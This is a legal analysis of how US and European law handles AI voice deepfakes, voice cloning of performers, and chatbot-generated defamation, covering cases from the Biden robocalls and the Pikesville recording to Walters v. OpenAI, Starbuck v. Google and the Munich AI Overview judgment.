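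The opposite reading is that the law worked only because Kramer used a telephone. If he had posted the recording on Instagram, the rules on caller ID and consent to calls would not have applied, and the FCC would have had no role. The Voting Rights Act and the state's voter suppression law might still have applied, but the jury's verdict shows how uncertain the state law was. Even using a telephone, Kramer could have avoided the fine by sending the same message from a number of his own, because the 2009 Act would not have applied.

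The second reading fits the evidence better. The $6 million fine was for using a false telephone number, and the only charge aimed directly at the false voice failed. The best counterexample is the Voting Rights Act claim, which does not depend on how the message reaches voters. However, the protection it offers is limited to people who are voting or trying to vote. The FCC's well-known ruling matters little under either reading, because the agency never used it to punish Kramer.

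### The Pikesville recording

The Maryland recording spread online, so telephone law did not cover it. In January 2024, a clip began to circulate in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. One Instagram account that posted it had more than 340,000 followers, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Eiswert received many hateful messages, and the school system temporarily removed him from the school. Callers overwhelmed its front desk, and police increased their presence there.

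Police concluded that the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had made the clip with AI. They said he was retaliating against Eiswert for opening an investigation into improper payments to a coach who was also Darien's roommate. Scott Shellenberger, the county's chief prosecutor, looked for a charge that covered the recording itself but told The Banner there was none.

Maryland's identity fraud statute already included a person's "voice print" in its list of personal identifying information. But according to *Criminal Law* (2025), an analysis the Maryland Department of Legislative Services wrote for legislators, the statute mostly punished people who used someone else's identity to get something of value, avoid a debt or escape the police. Prosecutors said Darien wanted revenge, which was not one of the listed purposes.

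Prosecutors settled on disturbing school activities, a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of six months. They added charges of theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. The main charge applied only because the victim ran a school, and Shellenberger said that otherwise his office would have had no clear way to prosecute anyone for the recording. A nurse or shop manager whose colleague faked the same remarks would have had to rely on a civil suit.

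Stephen Saltzburg, a law professor at George Washington University, disagreed that there was a gap. He told The Banner that someone could have done the same thing by splicing a tape recording, and called the case "a new form of fraud to commit old crimes". He was right about the tape, but the old law was still inadequate, because Maryland prosecutors would have had the same trouble with a spliced tape in 1985. The gap rarely mattered then because few people had the skill or patience to make a convincing fake, which software later made easy.

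In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to disturbing school operations, accepting that the evidence could convict him but not admitting guilt. Prosecutors dropped the other charges. They had asked for six months in jail, but the judge gave him four, citing his apology, according to KVIA.

Darien is now serving a far longer sentence for a crime separate from the recording. Investigators searching his online accounts found sexual images of teenage boys, and in November 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to about two decades in prison for sexually exploiting a child, as WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026) reports.

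Eiswert sued Darien and the school system in January 2025, accusing the school system of hiring Darien carelessly and refusing to correct the record. The parties settled later that year on undisclosed terms. A faked recording that destroys someone's reputation fits defamation law well, because the law has never required the false statement to be in writing or in the defendant's own voice. But a defamation award against Darien alone might have been worth little, since he was in custody by then.

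### What happened to House Bill 1425

Two bills introduced in Maryland in early 2025 would have closed the gap in the identity fraud statute. House Bill 1425 and its Senate counterpart would have made it a felony to use AI or a deepfake to impersonate someone with intent to defraud, mislead or harm. The House bill did not advance after its committee hearing on 11 March. Katie Fry Hester, who sponsored the Senate version, blamed the lack of time in the legislature's 90-day annual session.

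The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, had also objected to the bill's wording. Its *Memorandum of Opposition Unless Amended* (2026) criticized the bill for returning that year without amendments that the two sides had negotiated in 2025. The association particularly wanted to remove the word "mislead". A film that recreates a real politician with AI might mislead some viewers without harming anybody. Hester told The Banner that legislators added the phrase "to cause harm" so that the bill would not infringe the First Amendment.

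The Senate passed the new version by 45 votes to 0 and the House by 132 to 0. The governor signed it in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law* (2026), a person who uses AI with fraudulent intent to harm someone by impersonating them can go to prison for five years, or ten if there are two or more victims. Victims can also sue for an order to stop the conduct.

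The law would probably cover what police accused Darien of doing, but it defines "harm" as physical injury, serious emotional distress or economic damage, so a ruined reputation counts only if it leads to one of those. Eiswert received threats and was removed from his job, so serious emotional distress would be easy to argue.

A "deepfake representation" can be an audio recording, but it must be "indistinguishable" from a real person, and the law defines that word only in terms of images. A defendant could argue that no sound recording meets the definition. Prosecutors can avoid this problem when the defendant used AI, because the offence covers the use of "artificial intelligence or a deepfake representation". Although a faked voice prompted the law, it might not cover voices faked without AI, such as the one on Saltzburg's spliced tape.

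Other states reached this point sooner. Washington and Pennsylvania, like New Hampshire, had laws against harmful non-sexual deepfakes of private people by the end of 2025. (Tennessee's better-known law on cloned voices grew out of the complaints of musicians.)

### Why older election laws missed deepfakes

American election law traditionally regulates campaign money and the mechanics of voting. It requires political committees to disclose who paid for an advertisement, and many states punish lies about where, when or how to vote. A faked video of a candidate using a racial slur breaks neither kind of rule. A federal statute forbids fraudulently speaking on behalf of a rival candidate, but that provision applies only to candidates and people working for them, not to a supporter acting alone.

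Courts had deliberately created part of the gap that election deepfakes exposed. Some states once had broader bans on false statements about candidates, but federal appeals courts struck down Minnesota's in 2014 and Ohio's in 2016. The Supreme Court had already held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. The appeals judges also did not want officials deciding which political claims were true in the middle of a campaign.

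A candidate can still sue for defamation, but public figures must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The maker of a deepfake usually knows it is false. The greater difficulty is that a faked clip that appears a week before polling day will have had its effect long before a trial.

Texas and California passed the first laws on election deepfakes in 2019. The Texas law covered only videos, so it would not have applied to Kramer's recording. By May 2026, when Maryland joined them, 30 states had such laws, according to Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. These laws typically ban realistic fakes of candidates in the weeks before an election, or require a label on them.

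### *Kohls v. Bonta*

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes conservative political videos, posted a mock advertisement for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. In it, a clone of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it to a much larger audience without the label. Governor Gavin Newsom of California said such videos should be illegal. He signed two deepfake laws on 17 September, and Kohls sued the same day.

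Assembly Bill 2839 banned people from distributing "materially deceptive" media about candidates, election officials or voting equipment. The ban began 120 days before an election and in some cases continued for 60 days after it. It covered only distributors who knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Almost anyone who received such a fake could sue. The law allowed parody only with a label at least as large as the largest other text in the video, and on Kohls's video such a label would have filled the screen.

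Judge John Mendez suspended nearly all of the law on 2 October 2024, 15 days after it took effect, and struck it down the following August. Because the law singled out speech by its content, he applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of protecting it. He accepted that fair elections are a compelling interest, but called the statute "a hammer instead of a scalpel". It covered fakes that were merely likely to hurt a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, as much political satire sets out to do. He reasoned that California could have answered false videos with true information, or banned only falsehoods that cause a legally recognised harm, such as interference with voting.

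Mendez struck down the other law, Assembly Bill 2655, which required platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230. He therefore did not have to decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. California passed both laws within two months of Newsom's complaint about the Harris video, but within a year it could enforce neither as written.

Some laws of this kind could still survive after these decisions. Kohls also challenged Minnesota's election-deepfake law, and in January 2025 a federal judge there refused to suspend it, partly because it did not cover his labelled parodies. A narrower California statute, limited to fakes that deceive people about how to vote or frighten them away from the polls, would have a much better chance of surviving. It could also have covered Kramer's calls, but it would not have covered the faked slur, which is the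 example that worries candidates most.

Maryland's election-deepfake law, signed alongside its impersonation law in 2026, combines both approaches. According to the Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law*, it bans knowingly or recklessly using a deepfake to produce materially false information, and it requires the state's election administrator to publish corrections when someone credibly reports election misinformation. The ban could face the same objections as California's, although Mendez's ruling does not bind courts in Maryland. The duty to publish corrections should avoid those objections because it doesn't restrict anyone's speech.

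## AI copies of performers' voices

In July 2023 the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage heard a podcast partly narrated by a synthetic voice that sounded to them exactly like Lehrman, who had never recorded the words. They traced it to Lovo, a company that sold computer-generated voice-overs by subscription. The actors complained that customers could now use their voices without hiring them. The narration did not mislead voters, as the fake Biden calls did, or damage anyone's reputation, as the Pikesville clip did.

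Before voice cloning, performers who controlled their recordings also controlled most of the market for their voices, because anyone else who wanted new material in a performer's voice needed a human impersonator, and few impersonators are good enough.

### Copyright covers the recording

The copyright in a sound recording covers the particular sounds captured in it. Nobody may copy, remix or sell those sounds without permission, but under US copyright law the owner's rights do not extend to an independent recording of other sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate" the original. A tribute band that records a hit note for note, including the singer's rasp, does not infringe the copyright in the original recording. It may still owe money to the songwriter, who has a separate copyright in the song.

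Copyright protects a fixed piece of expression, such as one recorded reading of a script, but not the voice that produced it. A clone that reads a new script makes new sounds, so in copyright law it resembles a tribute band imitating the original performer. Training may be different, because developers normally copy the original recordings to build the clone.

### The right of publicity

The right of publicity is a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity, including their name, face and, in many states, voice. It comes from state law, and there is no general federal version. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit applied California's version to an imitation of a singer's voice. Bette Midler had declined to appear in a Ford commercial, so the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to copy her. The agency had permission to use the song and made its own recording,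 so Midler had no copyright claim. The court held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was a tort.

New York's law is much older. Around 1900, a flour company put a portrait of a teenager, Abigail Roberson, on about 25,000 advertising posters without asking her. She sued for invasion of privacy because she objected to the humiliation, not the loss of a modelling fee. In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box* (1902), New York's highest court ruled against her, four to three. The majority found no right to privacy in earlier cases, feared that creating one would lead to a great many lawsuits, and suggested that the legislature could act instead.

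In 1903, New York's legislature made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and it let the person sue. Tort law can cover new harms only when judges are willing to extend it, and New York's judges were not. But Georgia's highest court recognised a similar right in 1905 without a statute. New York's legislature added "voice" to its law in 1995.

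### What Lehrman and Sage alleged

The actors sued Lovo in federal court in New York in May 2024, and Lovo asked the judge, J. Paul Oetken, to dismiss every claim. Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025) takes the actors' account as true, as a judge must at that stage.

According to that account, an anonymous buyer on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers, paid Lehrman $1,200 in 2020 for recordings and promised to use them only for research. Another buyer had paid Sage $400 in 2019 to record what he described as test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only. Lovo's lawyers later identified the first buyer as a Lovo employee, and the actors say the second was a co-founder. Lovo used the recordings to clone both voices and sold the clones as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". When the actors objected, the company replied that it had permission and that sales were negligible. The actors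 allege that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice.

| Claim | Ruling in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived |
| Copyright: use of Sage's actual recording in promotions | Survived |
| Copyright: training the software on the recordings | Dismissed, but the actors could try again |
| Copyright: new speech produced by the clones | Dismissed |
| Federal trademark law: false association and false advertising | Dismissed |
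| New York's 1903 law, as amended | Survived |
| New York consumer-protection law | Survived |
| Fraud, unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed |

### The claims under general law

The contract claim survived because the Fiverr messages set out the work, the price and the limits on how the work could be used. Lovo objected that the messages did not name it as a party, but Oetken held that Lovo's agents could bind the company under their screen names. This claim helps only people who dealt with the company, so an actor whose voice a developer had copied from YouTube would have no contract to enforce.

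Lovo had played part of Sage's real recording beside the clone in a presentation to investors, which was ordinary copying. The training claim failed because the complaint never explained what training involves, so Judge Oetken could not tell which of the actors' rights Lovo might have infringed. (The BBC's *Federal judge says voice-over artists' AI lawsuit can move forward* reported that this claim would proceed, but it could proceed only if the actors rewrote it.) The claim about the clones' new speech failed because of the rule on imitations, and Oetken saw no reason to treat software differently from a human impressionist.

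Trademark law protects signs that tell buyers where a product comes from. Oetken accepted that a voice can be such a sign, even if its owner is not a celebrity, but Lehrman and Sage sold their voices as the product itself. He compared them to Babe Ruth, whose daughters had lost a suit over photographs of him in a baseball calendar because the pictures were part of the calendar's contents and did not indicate who had published it. Oetken also imagined a newcomer to the profession whose natural voice sounded like Sage's. Because a trademark claim does not require intent, Sage could have sued the newcomer for using that voice under the actors' theory. The false-advertising claim failed largely because Lovo had openly marketed the voices as clones.

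The fraud claim failed partly because it largely repeated the contract claim, and partly because New York limits fraud damages to money actually lost, excluding profits the victim might have made. Oetken dismissed the other common-law claims mainly because the 1903 statute displaces them. New York still has no judge-made right to one's own identity, more than a century after *Roberson*.

### The claim under the 1903 law

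Lovo's main argument relied on a 2021 amendment that added a provision on "digital replicas" of dead performers to New York law. Lovo inferred that the law did not cover replicas of living ones. Oetken's simpler explanation was that living people already had protection, so legislators did not need to add it. In 2018 the state's highest court had held, in a suit by the actress Lindsay Lohan over a video-game character, that a computer-generated image could count as a "portrait". Oetken saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait".

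Lovo also argued that the actors had sued too late, because the law allows only one year from first publication. It had first publicised the clones well over a year before the suit. But a new publication can start a new one-year period, and a clone, unlike an old photograph, keeps producing new material. Oetken left the timing question for later. He also ruled that Lovo could not avoid the claim by giving the voices invented names, because he thought allowing that would create a "massive, judicially created loophole".

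The consumer-protection claim depended on the claim under the 1903 law. Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights in everything they made. If the 1903 law covers clones, a subscriber who used the Kyle Snow clone in an advertisement could be liable to Lehrman, so the promise was misleading. The actors could sue over the promise because it had helped Lovo take their customers.

The reasoning is persuasive, particularly on "voice", because the word does not refer to any one technology. But it is one trial judge's reading of state law, and other courts do not have to follow it.

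### Lovo's bankruptcy and newer lawsuits

The actors rewrote their training claim in July 2025, and Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss it, according to the case timeline on ChatGPT Is Eating the World. On 27 May 2026, about three weeks before the hearing, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a business's assets to pay its creditors. The filing automatically halted the suit under the rules cited in Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). No public report of the suit resuming had appeared by early December.

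Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities estimate is too small to include much for the actors' claims. If the actors win, they may have to share Lovo's remaining assets with everyone else whose voice it used without permission.

Other performers are suing richer companies. David Greene, a former host on the US broadcaster NPR, says a voice in Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations, copies his. Google has said it used a paid actor. If so, the case resembles Oetken's example of the newcomer who sounds like Sage. In October a California judge rejected Google's request to end the case at the outset, according to Coats's *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (2026). Book narrators have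 also sued over the use of their voices to develop AI, and Google and Meta asked judges in August to dismiss those suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). The singer Jason Isbell and other musicians have filed a proposed class action against the music generator Suno, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*.

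### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee already protected names, photographs and likenesses under a 1984 law that Elvis Presley's estate helped bring about. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, in force since 1 July 2024, added voices. It defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether real or simulated. The definition does not mention AI, so it can also cover a human impressionist's imitation.

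The Act covers more than advertising. Anyone who makes a person's voice available to the public, knowing that the person has not authorised it, can be liable. A company can also be liable for supplying a tool whose primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorisation. A general-purpose voice generator might not meet that test if most of its customers use voices that the company has licensed.

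### The NO FAKES bill

Senators have been trying to create a federal right since 2023. The bill introduced in May 2026 is the fourth version, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June and sent an amended text to the full Senate six days later. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

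The US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. The definition covers performances the person never gave and real ones that software has materially altered. Everyone, famous or not, would have the right to authorize such replicas of themselves, and the right could last for up to 70 years after death. A living person could license a replica for at most ten years at a time and could not sell the right itself. These limits would keep a young actor from signing away their voice for life.

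The bill would make anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised replica public liable. Makers of cloning tools would be liable only if the tool is mainly for copying specifically identified people without permission, or if they market it that way. Lovo could have argued that two disputed voices among thousands did not meet that test. It would have had more trouble defending its advertisements, which used the Kyle Snow voice, although it could have argued that it believed it had permission. The bill covers only conduct after it becomes law, so it would not help Lehrman or Sage.

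Under the bill, platforms would have to remove a replica after receiving a valid notice. The bill is explicitly classed as intellectual property law, which Section 230 does not override, so a platform that ignored a notice could not use Section 230 as a defense.

### Denmark's proposal

In June 2025 the Danish government proposed giving people similar rights by amending the country's Copyright Act, the kind of law that Oetken held does not protect voices. One part of the draft protected performers against digital imitations of their performances, and the other protected everyone against realistic, digitally generated imitations of personal characteristics such as their face or voice. Both parts required consent before anyone made an imitation public, and the protection lasted until 50 years after the person's death. The government hoped the changes would take effect on 31 March 2026, but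 they were still a proposal at the end of 2025.

### Parody and news

New York's 1903 law avoids most conflicts with free speech because it covers only advertising and trade, and courts exempt newsworthy uses. But that limit also leaves out many victims. The law would not have helped Eric Eiswert even if he had been a principal in New York, because the faked recording of him was not used to sell anything. A law broad enough to cover him would also cover Christopher Kohls's mock advertisement with Kamala Harris's cloned voice, unless it exempted parody.

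The NO FAKES bill exempts replicas used in commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, and in genuine news reports to which they are relevant. It also allows documentaries and biographical films to use replicas, even with some fictionalisation, as long as they do not give the false impression that the person took part. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

Critics doubt that the exceptions will work in practice. The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, oppose the bill and warn of a "heckler's veto", in which someone could silence a speaker by complaining, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt also raised First Amendment concerns before the committee vote, as Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your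 Right* reports.

The bill has stronger safeguards against wrongful removal than the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A person who sends a notice must state a good-faith belief that no exception applies, and a knowingly false notice costs the sender at least $25,000. A notice also counts as knowingly false if the sender did not consider the exceptions in good faith. The user who posted the material can contest its removal, but must provide a notarised signature and an address, which an anonymous satirist may not want to give. The platform may then restore the material after 14 days if nobody has sued, but it does not have to.

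The critics still seem right about parody. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believes something is not a replica would owe only actual damages. That limit on damages does not cover a platform that recognises a replica and reasonably believes it is satire. If a court disagreed, the platform could owe $25,000 for that one video, or up to $750,000 if it had not made a good-faith effort to comply with the removal system. A cautious platform might therefore delete Kohls's video, even though it would probably qualify as parody. Extending the limit to reasonable mistakes about the exceptions would remove much of the incentive to delete such videos.

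Tennessee's Act has a similar list of exceptions, but they apply only where the First Amendment already protects the use, so they add little protection. Denmark's draft exempted caricature, satire, parody and social criticism unless the imitation was misinformation that could seriously harm other people's rights or interests. Under that rule, Elon Musk's repost of the Harris video without its parody label would be harder to defend than Kohls's original.

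## False accusations written by chatbots

On 3 May 2023, a journalist named Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the summary falsely identified Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, as a man accused of embezzlement. Eric Eiswert could sue the man accused of faking his voice because a person had chosen the words and meant them to do damage, but nobody had chosen ChatGPT's words about Walters. Walters sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that defended OpenAI, describes his suit as the first to claim that an AI developer had defamed someone through a "hallucination", a false statement that a language model generates as fluently as a true one.

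### What the victim must prove

The exact elements of defamation (a false statement that harms someone's reputation) vary between states. In Delaware, where an activist is suing Google over its chatbot, the claimant must prove that:

1. the statement was defamatory, meaning that it would tend to damage a person's reputation;
2. the defendant published it, which only requires communicating it to one person other than the claimant;
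3. it referred to the claimant;
4. the person who received it would understand it as defamatory;
5. it caused injury.

Some accusations are defamation *per se*, which means the claimant does not have to prove a financial loss. In most states, these include accusations of serious crimes.

The First Amendment adds an element that, unlike these, concerns the speaker's state of mind. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) the Supreme Court held that a public official must prove "actual malice", and it later extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant, whether or not motivated by spite, knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Recklessness requires that the speaker actually doubted the statement and made it anyway, so carelessness is not enough. The claimant must prove actual malice by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher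 standard than in most civil cases. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) the Court allowed states to require less fault when the claimant is a private person, but not to impose liability without any fault, and most states require negligence.

A claimant suing an organisation must show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. If a newspaper printed the lie, the claimant can question the reporter and read the editor's emails. For most chatbot output, there is no such person. The model has no beliefs that a court could examine, its engineers finished training it before the user typed the question, and no employee reads the answer before the user does. A claimant can still argue that people at the company learned of the falsehood and let the software repeat it or, as Walters did, that the company was at fault for releasing software it knew would invent things.

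### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington state's attorney general, and asked for a summary. According to the think tank AEI, ChatGPT warned him that it could not open the link and had no information about the period in which the complaint was filed. It generated a summary anyway, in which the Foundation accused Walters of defrauding it and embezzling its money. Walters was not a party to the real lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of either offence.

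According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. He did not publish it.

In January 2024 the Georgia court refused to dismiss the case. It gave no explanation, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The two sides then exchanged evidence, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial because no factual dispute requires one. She gave three reasons, each sufficient by itself.

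Cason held that the output was not defamatory because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as a statement of fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and ChatGPT had replied to Riehl that it could not read the document it was supposedly summarising. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that Riehl admitted he had not believed the output.

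Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements" about people. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, according to the ABA Journal. She relied on OpenAI's warnings and on its expert's testimony that the company led the industry in reducing errors. Walters had not rebutted the expert.

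Even a private claimant would have lost without proof of negligence. Walters also had to prove actual malice, because Cason accepted the argument in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) that Walters was a public figure. Walters pointed out that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate, but he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false.

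Walters conceded that the output had caused him no loss. He had also never asked OpenAI for a retraction, a step Georgia law requires before a claimant can recover punitive damages.

The decision is a limited victory for AI companies because it is one trial judge's order and its ruling on defamatory meaning depends heavily on what Riehl knew. He had the real complaint, knew the subject and received a specific warning that the software could not read the document. A homeowner who looks up a builder and reads a confidently worded accusation of fraud has none of those advantages.

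The ruling on negligence could affect many more people. If a company counts as careful whenever it makes fewer errors than its rivals, the company with the fewest errors will never be negligent, however many people its software defames. But the ruling depended on evidence that Walters did not rebut. Another claimant could hire an expert to testify that the company had skipped a cheap and effective check. Goldman, who thinks the suit was bogus, worries about the same passage because he expects arguments over industry standards to be expensive and to give claimants a way to wear defendants down.

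### *Starbuck v. Google*

Walters never complained to OpenAI before suing, whereas Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, says he complained to Google for almost two years. The trial judge's opinion, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), takes his account as true only to decide Google's motion to dismiss.

According to that account, Starbuck found in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution if asked. He complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Google combined Bard with its newer system, Gemini, in February 2024. Later that month the employee told Starbuck that she had been unable to help and had handed in her resignation. He sent written notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025, which Google's legal department received.

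Starbuck is suing over 22 outputs that he says Google's AI tools generated between 14 August, two days after the second notice, and 17 October. Five are from the first day, including one with a claim that someone had accused him of raping a minor. Four of the 22 placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Others described him as having criminal convictions and an ex-wife who does not exist, and as having pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. He alleges that the tools also invented sources for their claims. Google does not argue that any of the outputs are true.

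On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. Google had assumed for its motion that AI output "can be defamatory", so she did not decide whether it can, and she took no position on whether claims like Starbuck's are viable. Delaware's standard at this stage is also unusually low. A complaint survives if success is possible, whereas federal courts require success to be plausible.

#### Publication

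Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the outputs. He mentioned his children and colleagues, and two people who had approached him in 2025. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other apparently believed that he had taken part in the riot. He also alleged that Google's AI had "admitted" giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users.

The figure came from the chatbot. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to rely on the chatbot's output here while claiming that it constantly produced false statements about him. Adams replied that she could not assume at this stage that the chatbot's output was never accurate, and that it might conceivably track its users and have counted them correctly.

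That reasonably applies a very generous standard, but the number is probably worthless. A chatbot ordinarily has no access to records of other people's conversations, and a language model can invent precise statistics just as it can invent criminal convictions. Google's logs would be much better evidence of how many people asked about Starbuck and what they read. He can now seek those records through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that the two people who approached Starbuck might have to be named and questioned.

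Google also relied on *Walters*, arguing that no reasonable person would believe the outputs given the warnings it displayed. Adams distinguished that case because Cason had ruled after discovery, with evidence of which warnings Riehl saw. Nobody had yet established what warnings Google showed to people who asked about Starbuck. Delaware law also does not require proof that the recipient believed the statement, so a claim there could succeed even if the reader was as sceptical as Riehl.

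#### Malice

For the motion, both sides accepted that Starbuck was a public figure. His best evidence of actual malice is the pair of notices to Google's legal department. Adams had not seen them, because neither side had filed copies. She reasoned that they might have identified the same 22 accusations and reached the people responsible for the outputs, who might then have done nothing. Google objected that its legal department does not control what the AI generates. Adams would not assume that, since building and managing such a system is a team effort.

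Starbuck also quoted chatbot output admitting to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but declined to disregard it before discovery. The supposed admission deserves even less weight than the user count, because a chatbot that generates false accusations against Starbuck can also generate a false motive for Google, especially in response to leading questions, which Google suspects Starbuck asked.

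To win at trial, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence about particular people at Google. An email in which an engineer acknowledged the rape accusation and decided not to block it would probably be enough. Records showing that staff tried to fix the problem and failed would be much less damaging to Google.

#### Damages

Google argued for applying the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, because it does not presume damages in defamation cases. Adams did not have to choose between the two states' laws, because Tennessee law treats emotional distress as an injury and Starbuck had described his fear that someone would attack him or his family over the accusations. He said that police had arrested a person for threatening to kill him, and that his fear had grown since the assassination of the commentator Charlie Kirk.

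### Wolf River Electric and James Keene

Readers believed a false AI-written claim about Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, and the company lost money as a result. Neither happened in Walters's case. Late in 2024, Wolf River's sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued Wolf River. The attorney general had sued several other solar companies, and Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above ordinary search results, had apparently included Wolf River among them.

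The company sued on 11 March 2025 in a Minnesota state court. Google moved the case to federal court that summer, and the judge scheduled a pretrial conference for 23 July, according to Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025). By early December 2026 there was no public report of a ruling on whether Google is liable.

Wolf River is probably a private claimant, so it should have to prove only negligence. The case could require a court to decide what a careful company would do before publishing an AI-written accusation. One fairly simple precaution would be to have the software check, before displaying a statement that a business has been sued, whether any of the pages it cites names that business as a defendant.

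James Keene's case against Google in Illinois is further along. Keene says he is a former FBI operative. The television series *Black Bird* dramatised his attempt to get a confession from a suspected serial killer in prison. He alleges that in May 2025, AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence, and later that it was for murdering three women. The software seems to have confused him with the suspect.

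Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the claim to proceed in September 2026. Google had argued that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking the Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Durkin found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, one who is public only for certain subjects, so Keene must prove actual malice.

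Keene's amended complaint of 14 October shows both the strength and the weakness of relying on notice. He says that he complained three times in mid-2025 and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error by its AI. In June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, an Overview allegedly still described him as serving life without parole. If he can prove this, he has a good argument that Google knew about that falsehood and let it continue. But he is also suing over newer statements, including one in September 2026 that he was a "former drug-dealing kingpin". His earlier complaints were about the murders, so they did not give Google notice that this later claim was false. Notice works less well for a language model than for a newspaper, which can stop printing an error, because the model can produce a different error about the same person the following week.

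### The Munich judgment

On 20 January 2026 someone typed the name of a German publisher's online shop into Google. The search box suggested adding the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). Google's AI Overview began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices. It described subscription traps and unanswered letters, linked the publisher to unrelated companies, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A second search six days later produced similar accusations.

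The publisher and a related company sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed the senders to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment the text had changed, and newer Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

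On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google not to repeat most of the accusations. The judgment, LG München I (2026), sets a maximum fine of €250,000 for each violation. The order is an interim injunction, so Google did not have to pay damages.

Google's defence was that it had only displayed information from other people's websites. German courts have long allowed search engines to wait to act until someone reports an obvious violation, because no search engine could check every page it lists and the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich judges held that this reasoning does not apply to an AI Overview. The Overview was Google's own statement because it answered the question in its own words and structure. It also contained accusations that did not appear on any of the linked pages. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention either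 claimant.

The judges added that people can use the internet without AI summaries, and that Google could compare a summary with its source pages. They were not persuaded that the links let readers check the claims. German law already holds newspapers liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it, since many people read only the front page. The judges also observed that the feature would be much less useful than Google claims if users had to verify every Overview.

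The court also considered what would happen to victims if Google won. Victims could not sue the websites, because the websites had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim whose case required some investigation would have no remedy against anyone. The judges treated this gap as a reason for holding Google directly responsible. They also gave little weight to Google's freedom of opinion, because an opinion generated by an algorithm does not express anyone's conviction.

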